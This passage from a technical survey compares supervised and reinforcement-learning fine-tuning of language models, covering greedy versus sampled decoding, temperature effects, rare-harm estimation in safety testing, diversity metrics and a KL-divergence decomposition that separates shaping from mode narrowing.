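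On a benchmark of real mechanical parts, this search raised the SFT model's score for matching surfaces from 63.3 to 70.0 out of 100 and the RL model's from 73.7 to 75.1, cutting the RL model's lead from 10.4 points to 5.1. The share of the SFT model's programs that failed to build a valid solid fell from 12.04% to 0.36%. Evidently, the SFT model often had a good operation among its candidates but did not rank it first.

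The RL model stayed ahead under both rules on all three benchmarks. On an easier one, where both models scored above 95, its lead was nearly the same under each rule (1.7 and 1.8 points). The scores leave out invalid programs, so the SFT model's two averages cover somewhat different parts. Because the search keeps the best of 12 at each step, the results are closer to pass@12 at each step than to pass@1, and they don't show how good a typical sample is.

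Some gains under greedy decoding persist when the model is sampled. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), which tested distillation for agents that use tools, selected tasks that the model had failed in all three attempts at temperature 0 and passed at least twice after training. At temperature 1, training raised a Qwen model's success rate on its 46 such tasks from 8.3% to 54.1%, and a Gemma model's rate on its 21 tasks from 2.9% to 39.0%. These averages exclude any tasks on which training did harm, because the evaluation selected only tasks that had improved.

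### How accuracy responds to temperature

Measuring accuracy at several temperatures shows more than measuring it at one. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers per problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, before and after GRPO. They used already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Before GRPO, a higher temperature lowered accuracy on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. Afterwards, accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, an effect they call "temperature distillation".

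One likely reason is that the rollouts were sampled at temperature 1. GRPO rewarded answers that were correct despite the randomness of sampling, so it made the model less likely to make the mistakes that greedy decoding avoids anyway. Qin and colleagues also suggest that GRPO makes solutions less sensitive to chance word choices. On one problem, they found that the model's success depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block".

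GRPO brought no significant improvement in how many problems the models could solve at all, as measured by pass@64 at each model's own best temperature. Neither pass@k nor a flat temperature curve shows how varied the correct answers are.

Other results fit the same pattern. In *LoOPSD* (2026), raising the reasoning temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the accuracy of two already fine-tuned Qwen3 models on school word problems. Accuracy stayed between 41.6% and 43.0% for the smaller model and between 73.6% and 75.9% for the larger. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that coding models tolerated increasingly high temperatures as GRPO training continued.

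Not all RL-trained models behave this way. In *Universal Reasoner* (2025), a GRPO-trained Qwen model's accuracy dropped from 44.8% under greedy decoding to 40.3% at temperature 0.6, and a Llama model's dropped from 30.6% to 25.3%. These drops suggest that a good deal of probability remained on worse answers. The paper suggests instead that the models had collapsed onto a single brittle solution, but a model that put nearly all its probability on one answer would mostly give that answer at temperature 0.6 too, so its accuracy would barely change.

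Training can also sharpen a model without any reward. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be more certain of their next token, using a single unlabelled problem and ten training steps. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and minimising it concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks rose from 29.2 to 51.1, about as high as the best RL-trained model in their comparison. These scores average eight answers per problem, so they don't show how much of the improvement greedy decoding would have given the original model without training.

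As the evaluation temperature rose, the entropy-minimised models became steadily less accurate, while the RL-trained models often became more accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimisation reinforces tokens that already rank first, which suits greedy decoding. They think RL lifts some unlikely but useful tokens into the middle ranks, where sampling needs a higher temperature to reach them. They did not test this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit the flat accuracy curves that Qin and colleagues found. Across these studies, accuracy after RL rose, fell or stayed level as temperature increased, so the shape of the curve doesn't reliably show whether a model was trained with RL.

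### Rare behaviour and safety testing

Greedy decoding can hide harmful answers as well as correct ones. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability q, the probability of at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is the pass@k formula with harmful answers in place of correct ones. When q is 0.01%, greedy decoding will normally show a refusal, but 10,000 samples will include a harmful answer 63% of the time. Fine-tuning could change q from 0.01% to 10%, or from 10% to 0.01%, without changing the greedy answer.

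In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open, safety-trained models without using jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests for which the greedy answer was harmful, and the share for which at least one of 10,000 samples at temperature 1 was harmful.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
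|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tie under greedy decoding differ by 10 points after 10,000 samples, and Angell and colleagues note that the safety ranking of models can change with the number of samples. Another language model judged which answers were harmful. If this judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, its mistakes alone would mark 63% of requests as leading to harm after 10,000 samples. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3 are lower than that, so the judge's error rate was probably below one in 10,000, at least on their answers.

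Developers can't draw 10,000 samples for every prompt that users might send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk from a much smaller test. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so they studied how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the highest score among many more prompts.

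Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 has p = 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.01, −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or two thirds of its earlier value. The forecast is then p = 0.046 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and p = 0.13 for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using only 900 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 prompts was to produce a harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. For example, if 100,000 prompts each have a 0.00001 probability of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

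The forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real users' prompts. This assumption fails if attackers adapt their prompts to the model. Most experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes far more computation. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling gave similarly accurate forecasts.

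Work in 2026 addresses both limits. Angell and colleagues sampled from a modified, less safe version of the model and reweighted the results to match the original, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording does not imply a low probability for others. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops another estimator for single rare events and suggests using its results in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

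*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses past conversations with users as realistic prompts, has a new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for misbehaviour. Developers can then predict the rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users encounter. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this kind of simulation loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough, so simulation complements the methods for estimating very small probabilities.

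### What a comparison should report

A comparison of SFT and RL needs several decoding results for every model, including the base model:

- Greedy accuracy, together with average single-sample accuracy at temperature 1 without top-p. A large gap between them in the base model warns that part of the gain from RL may come from avoiding unlikely tokens.
- Accuracy and pass@k at several temperatures, for the reasons given in the previous section. The order of the models may turn out not to depend on the temperature. In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), the ranking of the methods on hard mathematics problems and code was the same at all four temperatures tested.
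- The temperature of the RL rollouts, since evaluation at the same temperature may favour the RL-trained model.
- The token limit, and the share of answers that reached it or ended in a loop, separately for greedy and sampled answers.
- Any selection among samples, such as keeping the best of 12, and the number of candidates that each model was allowed.
- The number of training runs and the spread between them under each decoding rule.

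When testing for rare behaviour, the number of samples per prompt matters most. If a test finds no harmful answer in n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 samples. A harmless greedy answer gives no such limit, even if testers repeat the greedy decoding many times.

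## Output diversity and mode coverage: what is being counted

Greedy accuracy and pass@k measure only whether answers are right. To find out whether a fine-tuned model still gives a range of good answers, researchers also need a rule for when two answers count as different, and the choice of rule can determine whether the model looks varied or uniform.

### Levels of difference

Two answers to the same prompt can differ in several ways:

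- Wording: "x is 3" and "the solution is x = 3" make the same statement in different words.
- Meaning: two summaries of an article can pick out different points.
- Final answer: one solution can end in 3 and another in 5.
- Solution method: one solution can factor an equation and another can use the quadratic formula, with the same result.
- Stance: two essays can take opposite sides on a contested question.

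Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, call the first two levels form and content. They had people write sets of replies to someone asking what they had missed in the first 20 minutes. One set contained "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three other ways of saying that little had happened. Another ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?". Both sets vary in form, but only the second varies in content.

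Solution methods are harder to tell apart. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint (such as coordinate versus synthetic geometry). *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) uses a stricter test that requires the difference to change the whole path. Casework, counting the complement, and a recurrence relation would be three methods for one counting problem. The number of modes a model appears to have therefore depends partly on the definition researchers choose.

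For stance, Karouzos and colleagues distinguish distributional diversity, the statistical spread of the outputs, from representational diversity, the presence of different perspectives. A model could vary its arguments widely and still always take the same side. The usual measures can show that outputs have narrowed, but not which perspectives have disappeared.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

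Researchers measure within-prompt diversity by drawing several answers to each prompt, scoring how varied each set is and averaging the scores. They measure across-prompt diversity by taking one answer to each of many prompts and scoring them as a single set. Suppose a model writes the same poem every time it is asked about the sea, and a different poem, also the same every time, when it is asked about war. It has no within-prompt diversity but some across-prompt diversity. If it writes cheerful rhyming couplets on every topic, its across-prompt diversity in style is also low.

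Stasaski and Hearst (2022) note in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* that dialogue research traditionally measured across-prompt diversity. Within-prompt diversity is the relevant measure for pass@k and mode coverage (how many of the distinct good modes a model still samples at a realistic rate).

### How the measures work

Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more words, so they score lower. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). For single words, the formula is

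$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words if each word were drawn at random from the vocabulary with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 1,000, a random text of 100 words would contain about 95 different words, and a text of 1,000 words would contain about 632. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63, while EAD would stay at about 1. Real words are not equally frequent, so the correction is approximate. On Twitter text, Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell as texts got longer.

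Embedding measures use a second neural network, such as Sentence-BERT, to turn each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors.

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or is neutral towards it. To measure diversity, Stasaski and Hearst apply one to every pair of answers in both directions, adding 1 for each contradiction and subtracting 1 for each entailment. For example, three answers give six comparisons, and if two are contradictions, three are neutral and one is an entailment, the score is 1. Contradictions are a reasonable sign of variety in conversation, where people can agree or disagree, but in mathematics at least one of two contradictory final answers must be wrong.

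Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt a measure that ecologists use for the effective number of species. They put the similarities between n outputs in a matrix K, with ones on the diagonal, and find the eigenvalues λ of K/n. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose four outputs form two identical pairs, and outputs from different pairs have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2. Four identical outputs score 1, and four completely dissimilar ones score 4. If three outputs are identical and the fourth is completely different, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75. Two identical pairs with a similarity of 0.5 between the pairs also score 1.75, so the same score can result from an uneven split or from partial resemblance.

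The Vendi score is easier to interpret than the mean distance when there are many modes. In a large sample split evenly between 2, 4 or 8 unrelated modes, the mean distance is about 0.50, 0.75 or 0.88, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8. Both measures depend on the similarity function. A Vendi score computed from sentence embeddings gives the effective number of meanings that the embeddings distinguish, which may not match the number of solution methods.

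In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compare programs by structure and by behavior. To compare structure, they convert each program into an abstract syntax tree, replace all variable names with standard ones, and check how many small subtrees two programs share. Under this measure, a loop differs from a recursion, but renaming variables makes no difference. To compare behavior, they treat two programs as equivalent if both give the same outputs on every test input. This rule suits open-ended tasks, but when a task has one correct output for each input, all programs that pass the tests count as the same, however differently they work.

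Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, usually averaged over all positions in an answer. It comes directly from the model's probabilities and needs no second network.

### Which measures track meaning

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures in two ways. In one test, a language model wrote sets of answers at different temperatures, and a good measure should rise with the temperature. In the other, people wrote sets of answers that all varied in wording, but only some of the sets varied in content. Stasaski and Hearst later ran the same tests on NLI scores. The table gives rank correlations for replies in conversations.

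| Measure | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with varied content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI score | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI score weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct n-gram scores track temperature closely but detect varied content poorly, and Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form. On the content test, the confidence intervals for Sentence-BERT, both NLI scores and the human ratings overlap. The texts tested were short replies, and the measures may work less well on long mathematical solutions.

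### Hard cases

When a model phrases one idea in many ways, n-gram measures of diversity are high and embedding measures are low. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in Olmo 3, as a later section describes.

Many different wrong answers can also look like diversity. In GSM8K, each problem has one correct answer, so any other final answer is wrong. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that a rising count of unique answers may partly reflect falling accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) similarly points out that a random set of sentences can appear diverse in both form and content.

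Scoring only the correct answers avoids this problem but leaves some prompts without a diversity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) estimates diversity only for prompts with at least two correct answers. A missing value means that the model gave too few correct answers, not that its diversity was zero. Two models may also have scores for different prompts, so a difference between their averages can come from the prompts.

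Two solutions that reach the same final answer by different methods count as one when researchers count distinct final answers. An embedding network may also treat them as similar, because they discuss the same problem and use the same numbers. Researchers therefore usually have people or another language model compare the methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the strategies of four models with a reference set of human solutions to competition problems. All four models had strong final-answer accuracy, but each produced fewer distinct valid strategies than the reference set contained. On a subset of 20 problems, drawing more samples produced more strategies, but the gains diminished and the gap did not close.

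A model can have high token entropy while using only one method. Suppose a model writes a 100-token solution and chooses between two equally likely synonyms at ten positions, with everything else fixed. It can produce 1,024 different texts that all use the same method, and its average entropy is 0.1 bits per token. Another model might be equally likely to choose factoring or the quadratic formula at the first token, then write a fixed 100-token solution for that method. It uses two methods, but its average entropy is only 0.01 bits per token.

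This problem came up in an early argument about whether RLHF causes "mode collapse". A LessWrong post, *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, compared the next-token entropy of several OpenAI models, mostly on requests for a random number. On one prompt, a supervised fine-tuned model collapsed onto 97, while a later RLHF model did not. One commenter replied that token entropy could stay high even if every story ended in a wedding party. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured token-level and output diversity separately and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently.

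### The comparison by Kirk and colleagues

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model generates n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Including best-of-n helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of RL training.

The study trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. RLHF started from the SFT model and used PPO with a KL penalty, and best-of-n used n = 16. The models were tested on Reddit posts and on news articles, a new kind of input, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against reference summaries. Diversity was measured on 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs, sampled at temperature 1.

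RLHF produced better summaries than SFT on both kinds of input. Its within-prompt diversity was much lower than SFT's by EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, but the NLI score showed no meaningful difference. Across prompts, RLHF was only slightly less diverse than SFT. Best-of-16 was about as diverse as SFT across prompts, or more diverse, by EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, so the reward model alone can't explain RLHF's across-prompt drop. The main within-prompt comparison leaves out best-of-16, so it doesn't show whether the reward model alone could explain the larger drop there.

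Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to the SFT model. Both performance and within-prompt diversity fell. In this case, training did not behave as the formula for the optimum would suggest.

The diversity results come from summarisation only. In initial tests on a second task, instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the measures were unsuited to long outputs, and that the longer answers from RLHF models distorted the comparison. The second task provided the clearest evidence on generalisation, because RLHF's scores dropped much less than SFT's on instructions with several steps, which were the least familiar inputs. On the other new inputs, the two methods' scores dropped by about the same amount.

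### What later work changed

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed from the base model. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect of SFT with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in phrasing between answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On short-story prompts, SFT raised the overlap for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from 11.4 to 22.5, while its quality rating rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. Across six models and two sets of prompts, overlap increased in every case except for a Qwen3 model on the stories. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* also traces a loss of pass@k to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues found that the training data affects which stage removes the most diversity.

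Shypula and colleagues questioned whether diversity without quality is worth measuring. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampled 32 programs for each task, and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned an output on every test. Preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or RL) were less diverse than base and SFT models by embedding distance, but more diverse when only valid programs with different behaviour counted. However, their valid programs included more duplicates than those from SFT models.

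These results are compatible. One model might write 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, while another writes 28 valid programs with 14 different behaviours. The second model has more useful programs but also more duplicates. A weakness of one version of the measure is that it treats a valid program and a broken one as different, so a set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1.

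### Why pass@k is a different quantity

Pass@K depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so it doesn't measure their diversity, which depends on how the model divides that probability among them. Suppose two models each solve a problem 60% of the time. The first uses each of two methods with probability 0.30, and the second uses one with probability 0.59 and the other with probability 0.01. Both have a pass@8 of 99.9%, but in eight samples the first model produces an average of 1.88 different correct methods and the second produces 1.08. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* calls this average number of methods "distinct@K". Subtracting pass@K from it gives the expected number of correct methods beyond the first.

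Mode coverage also depends on the number of samples. The second model's rare method would appear in only 8% of sets of eight samples, but in 92% of sets of 256.

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* found a similar difference on GSM8K between GRPO and SFT, where the SFT data were the model's own correct answers. GRPO's pass@1 was about 6 points higher, but the differences at k = 8 and k = 32 were too small to distinguish from zero. Among correct solutions, distinct-3, which measures variety in wording, was 0.436 for GRPO and about 0.51 for SFT, with two training runs per method. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows and GRPO had more correct answers to pool for each problem.

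### When a drop in diversity is wanted

Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly half the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails. Removing the wrong answers eliminates all variety in its final answers without losing anything useful. Variety is also unnecessary when someone asks for a historical date.

Karouzos and colleagues write that much of the diversity lost in code consists of errors, but that the loss can do harm in creative writing and on contested questions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be better than RLHF for writing stories, searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, and choosing the best of several samples. Most users read only one answer, but when many people ask the same contested question, within-prompt diversity affects whether they all get the same view.

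## Distribution shaping and mode narrowing defined

Fine-tuning can make a model's output less varied by removing wrong answers, a change users usually want, or by removing some of the right ones. Here, distribution shaping means moving probability from wrong answers to right ones while keeping the relative probabilities of the right ones the same. Mode narrowing means concentrating probability on fewer of the right answers than the base model used. Both can happen in the same training run, so we need to measure them separately.

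### The filtered model

Perfect shaping would produce the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed. For a given prompt, let a(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, and let A₁ be its correct mass. The filtered model is

$$p^*(y) = \begin{cases} a(y)/A_1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the base model solves a quadratic equation by factoring with probability 0.3, solves it with the quadratic formula with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong with probability 0.6. Then A₁ is 0.4, and the filtered model factors with probability 0.75 and uses the formula with probability 0.25. In both models, a correct solution is three times as likely to come from factoring as from the formula. Anyone with an automatic checker can sample from the filtered model without training, by drawing answers from the base model until the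 checker accepts one. This takes 1/A₁ draws on average, or 2.5 in the example. An answer counts as correct if the checker accepts it, so the filtered model also keeps lucky guesses.

Many other distributions also give only correct answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, single out the filtered model because it is the closest of these to the base model. To see why, let q be any distribution that gives only correct answers. For every correct answer, a(y) = A₁p*(y), so

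$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel a) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{A_1\, p^*(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p^*) + \log \frac{1}{A_1}$$

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q ∥ p*) is zero only when q is the filtered model. The smallest possible distance is therefore log(1/A₁), which is 0.69 when the base model is right half the time and 4.6 when it is right 1% of the time. The opposite direction, KL(a ∥ q), is infinite for every candidate, so it can't be used to rank them.

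### The target of a KL-penalised reward

The background section gave the optimum of a reward with a KL penalty. If the reward v(y) is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the base model is the reference, this optimum is

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{a(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = (1 - A_1) + A_1 e^{1/\beta}$$

As explained there, the odds among correct answers stay the same as in the base model. So do the odds among wrong answers, and only the correct mass changes:

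$$\mu(\beta) = \frac{A_1 e^{1/\beta}}{(1 - A_1) + A_1 e^{1/\beta}}$$

The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by e^(1/β). With A₁ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.39, so the correct mass is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88. The table gives the target's correct mass for three base models.

| β | A₁ = 0.01 | A₁ = 0.1 | A₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
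| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

As β goes to zero, the correct mass goes to 1 and the target becomes the filtered model. Dymetman shows that the total variation distance between the two (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 1 − μ(β), the probability the target still puts on wrong answers. Even at β = 0.1, which Kruszewski and colleagues count as a strong penalty, the target is nearly the filtered model for a base model that is right 1% of the time. A run that reached its optimum would therefore come close to perfect shaping. Real runs often fall short, partly because a neural network may be unable to represent the filtered model, as the next section explains.

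The same β has different effects on different base models. A target that is right 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore considers the probability the target gives to correct answers easier to interpret than β.

The odds among correct answers stay the same only if all correct answers earn the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how sensitive the target is to small differences in reward. Suppose one correct answer earns 1.0 and another earns 0.9, perhaps because the reward includes a small bonus for brevity. The target then multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e^(0.1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 but more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.001, where the target gives the second answer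 almost no probability.

### Splitting a change into three parts

Let π be a tuned model and μ its correct mass on the prompt. Write π_R and a_R for the tuned and base models conditioned on giving a right answer, and π_W and a_W for the two models conditioned on giving a wrong one. The distribution a_R is the filtered model. Since the probability of any answer is the probability of its group times its probability within the group, the logarithm in the KL divergence splits into a sum:

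$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel a) = \underbrace{\mu \log \frac{\mu}{A_1} + (1-\mu) \log \frac{1-\mu}{1-A_1}}_{\text{correctness}} + \underbrace{\mu\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_R \parallel a_R)}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{(1-\mu)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_W \parallel a_W)}_{\text{wrong answers}}$$

The correctness part measures the change in the total probability of correct answers. The right-answer part measures the change in relative odds among correct answers, and the wrong-answer part does the same for wrong answers. Shaping increases the total probability of correct answers, so it affects the correctness part. Narrowing appears in the right-answer part, which is zero for the filtered model and for the penalised optimum at any β.

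A KL divergence is never negative, so none of the parts shows the direction of a change. The correctness part is positive whether the correct mass rises or falls, so we have to compare μ with A₁ to tell which happened. Likewise, the right-answer part is positive whether the model narrows to fewer right answers or spreads more evenly over them. We can distinguish these cases by comparing the entropy of π_R with that of a_R. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of right answers, like the Vendi score in the previous section.

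The right-answer part also includes changes in wording. Suppose a base model uses two methods equally often and chooses between two equally likely synonyms at ten places in each solution. If training makes the model always pick the same synonym at each place but doesn't change how often it uses each method, KL(π_R ∥ a_R) is 10 log 2, or 6.9. If training removes one of the methods but doesn't change the wording, the KL is log 2, or 0.69. A study of solution methods should therefore group the correct answers by method and compare the groups' probabilities.

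The total KL divergence can be large for reasons unrelated to right answers. Suppose a base model is right 10% of the time and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely wrong answers. If the tuned model always gives the same wrong answer from this set, the correctness part is 0.11, the right-answer part is zero and the wrong-answer part is 4.6. Yang found that tuned models often do repeat one wrong answer on problems they no longer solve.

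### A worked example with five answers

Dymetman illustrates the problem with a prompt that has five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The base model's probabilities are (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), so A₁ is 0.5 and the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Two of his candidates for a tuned model are:

- A near-filtered candidate, which keeps the filtered model's odds but leaves 7% of its probability on wrong answers: (0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042).
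- A narrow candidate, which mostly gives the third answer: (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01).

The table applies the three-part split to these candidates and to four other distributions: the base model, the filtered model, a model that always gives the first answer, and a sharpened model made by raising the base model's probabilities to the 4th power and rescaling them.

| Distribution | Correct mass | Correctness | Right answers | Wrong answers | Effective number of right answers |
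|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Near-filtered | 0.93 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.001 | 2.86 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.595 | 0.628 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 0.693 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sharpened (4th power) | 0.31 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0 | 2.08 |

For the narrow candidate, the correctness part is 0.98 log(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.5), or 0.595. Its right answers have conditional probabilities of 0.051, 0.051 and 0.898, and their KL divergence from the filtered model is 0.641. Multiplying this by the correct mass of 0.98 gives 0.628. More than half of the total change is therefore in the odds among right answers. This change is narrowing, because the effective number drops from 2.86 to 1.49, whereas almost all of the near-filtered candidate's change is shaping.

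The narrow candidate has the higher penalised reward when β is below about 0.064, since its value is 0.98 − 1.223β and the near-filtered candidate's is 0.93 − 0.441β. However, the narrow candidate is much further from the filtered model, with a total variation distance of 0.54 compared with 0.07. The filtered model would score higher than both at such small values of β, so their ranking matters only if training can't reach the filtered model.

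The forward KL divergence from the filtered model to each candidate gives the opposite ranking. This divergence equals −log μ + KL(a_R ∥ π_R). The total is 0.07 for the near-filtered candidate, 0.91 for the narrow one, and 0.69 for the base model. By this measure, the narrow candidate is further from the filtered model than the base model is, even though half of the base model's answers are wrong.

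The entropy of all the answers together cannot replace the three-part split, because shaping alone can raise or lower it. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one right and one wrong answer, so the odds among right answers cannot change. Total entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 as shaping raises the right answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls back to 0.325 as the probability rises to 0.9.

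In all of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, RL reduced the entropy of final answers to mathematics problems, for instance from 1.30 to 0.66 on average for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Where a problem has only one right final answer, shaping alone could produce such a drop, so the drop is likewise not evidence that the model uses fewer solution methods.

### Narrowing and pass@k

Pass@k on a single prompt depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so narrowing among those answers can't lower pass@k on that prompt. In the five-answer example, the narrow candidate has a higher pass@k than the base model at every k, and the model that always gives the first answer has a pass@k of 1.

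A fall in pass@k at large k is only indirectly connected to a loss of diversity, though Dymetman, and Kruszewski and colleagues, both describe it as one. If average pass@k falls, the correct mass must have fallen on at least one prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the tuned model is the penalised optimum on every prompt, since its correct mass is then never below the base model's. So when the pass@k curves of a base model and its tuned version cross, the tuned model does worse than this optimum on some test prompts. It could still match the optimum on the training prompts.

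Narrowing on some prompts can reduce the probability of a correct answer on others if the model also uses its most common method on problems that the method doesn't solve. Suppose method A solves 90 of 100 problems and method B solves all of them. On every problem, the base model uses A with probability 0.50, B with probability 0.20, and an approach that fails with probability 0.30. Both methods solve every training problem, so they earn the same reward. After tuning, the model uses A with probability 0.95, B with probability 0.01, and the failing approach with probability 0.04.

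| Model | Correct mass where both methods work | Correct mass where only B works | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 65% | 99.7% |
| Tuned model | 0.96 | 0.01 | 86.5% | 91.5% |

On the 90 problems where both methods work, the tuned model has narrowed without any loss of pass@k. The whole drop in pass@16 comes from the other ten problems, where answers that use A are wrong, so the loss appears as a fall in correct mass. Correct mass can also fall for reasons unrelated to narrowing, for example if the tuned model writes answers that are too short for hard problems.

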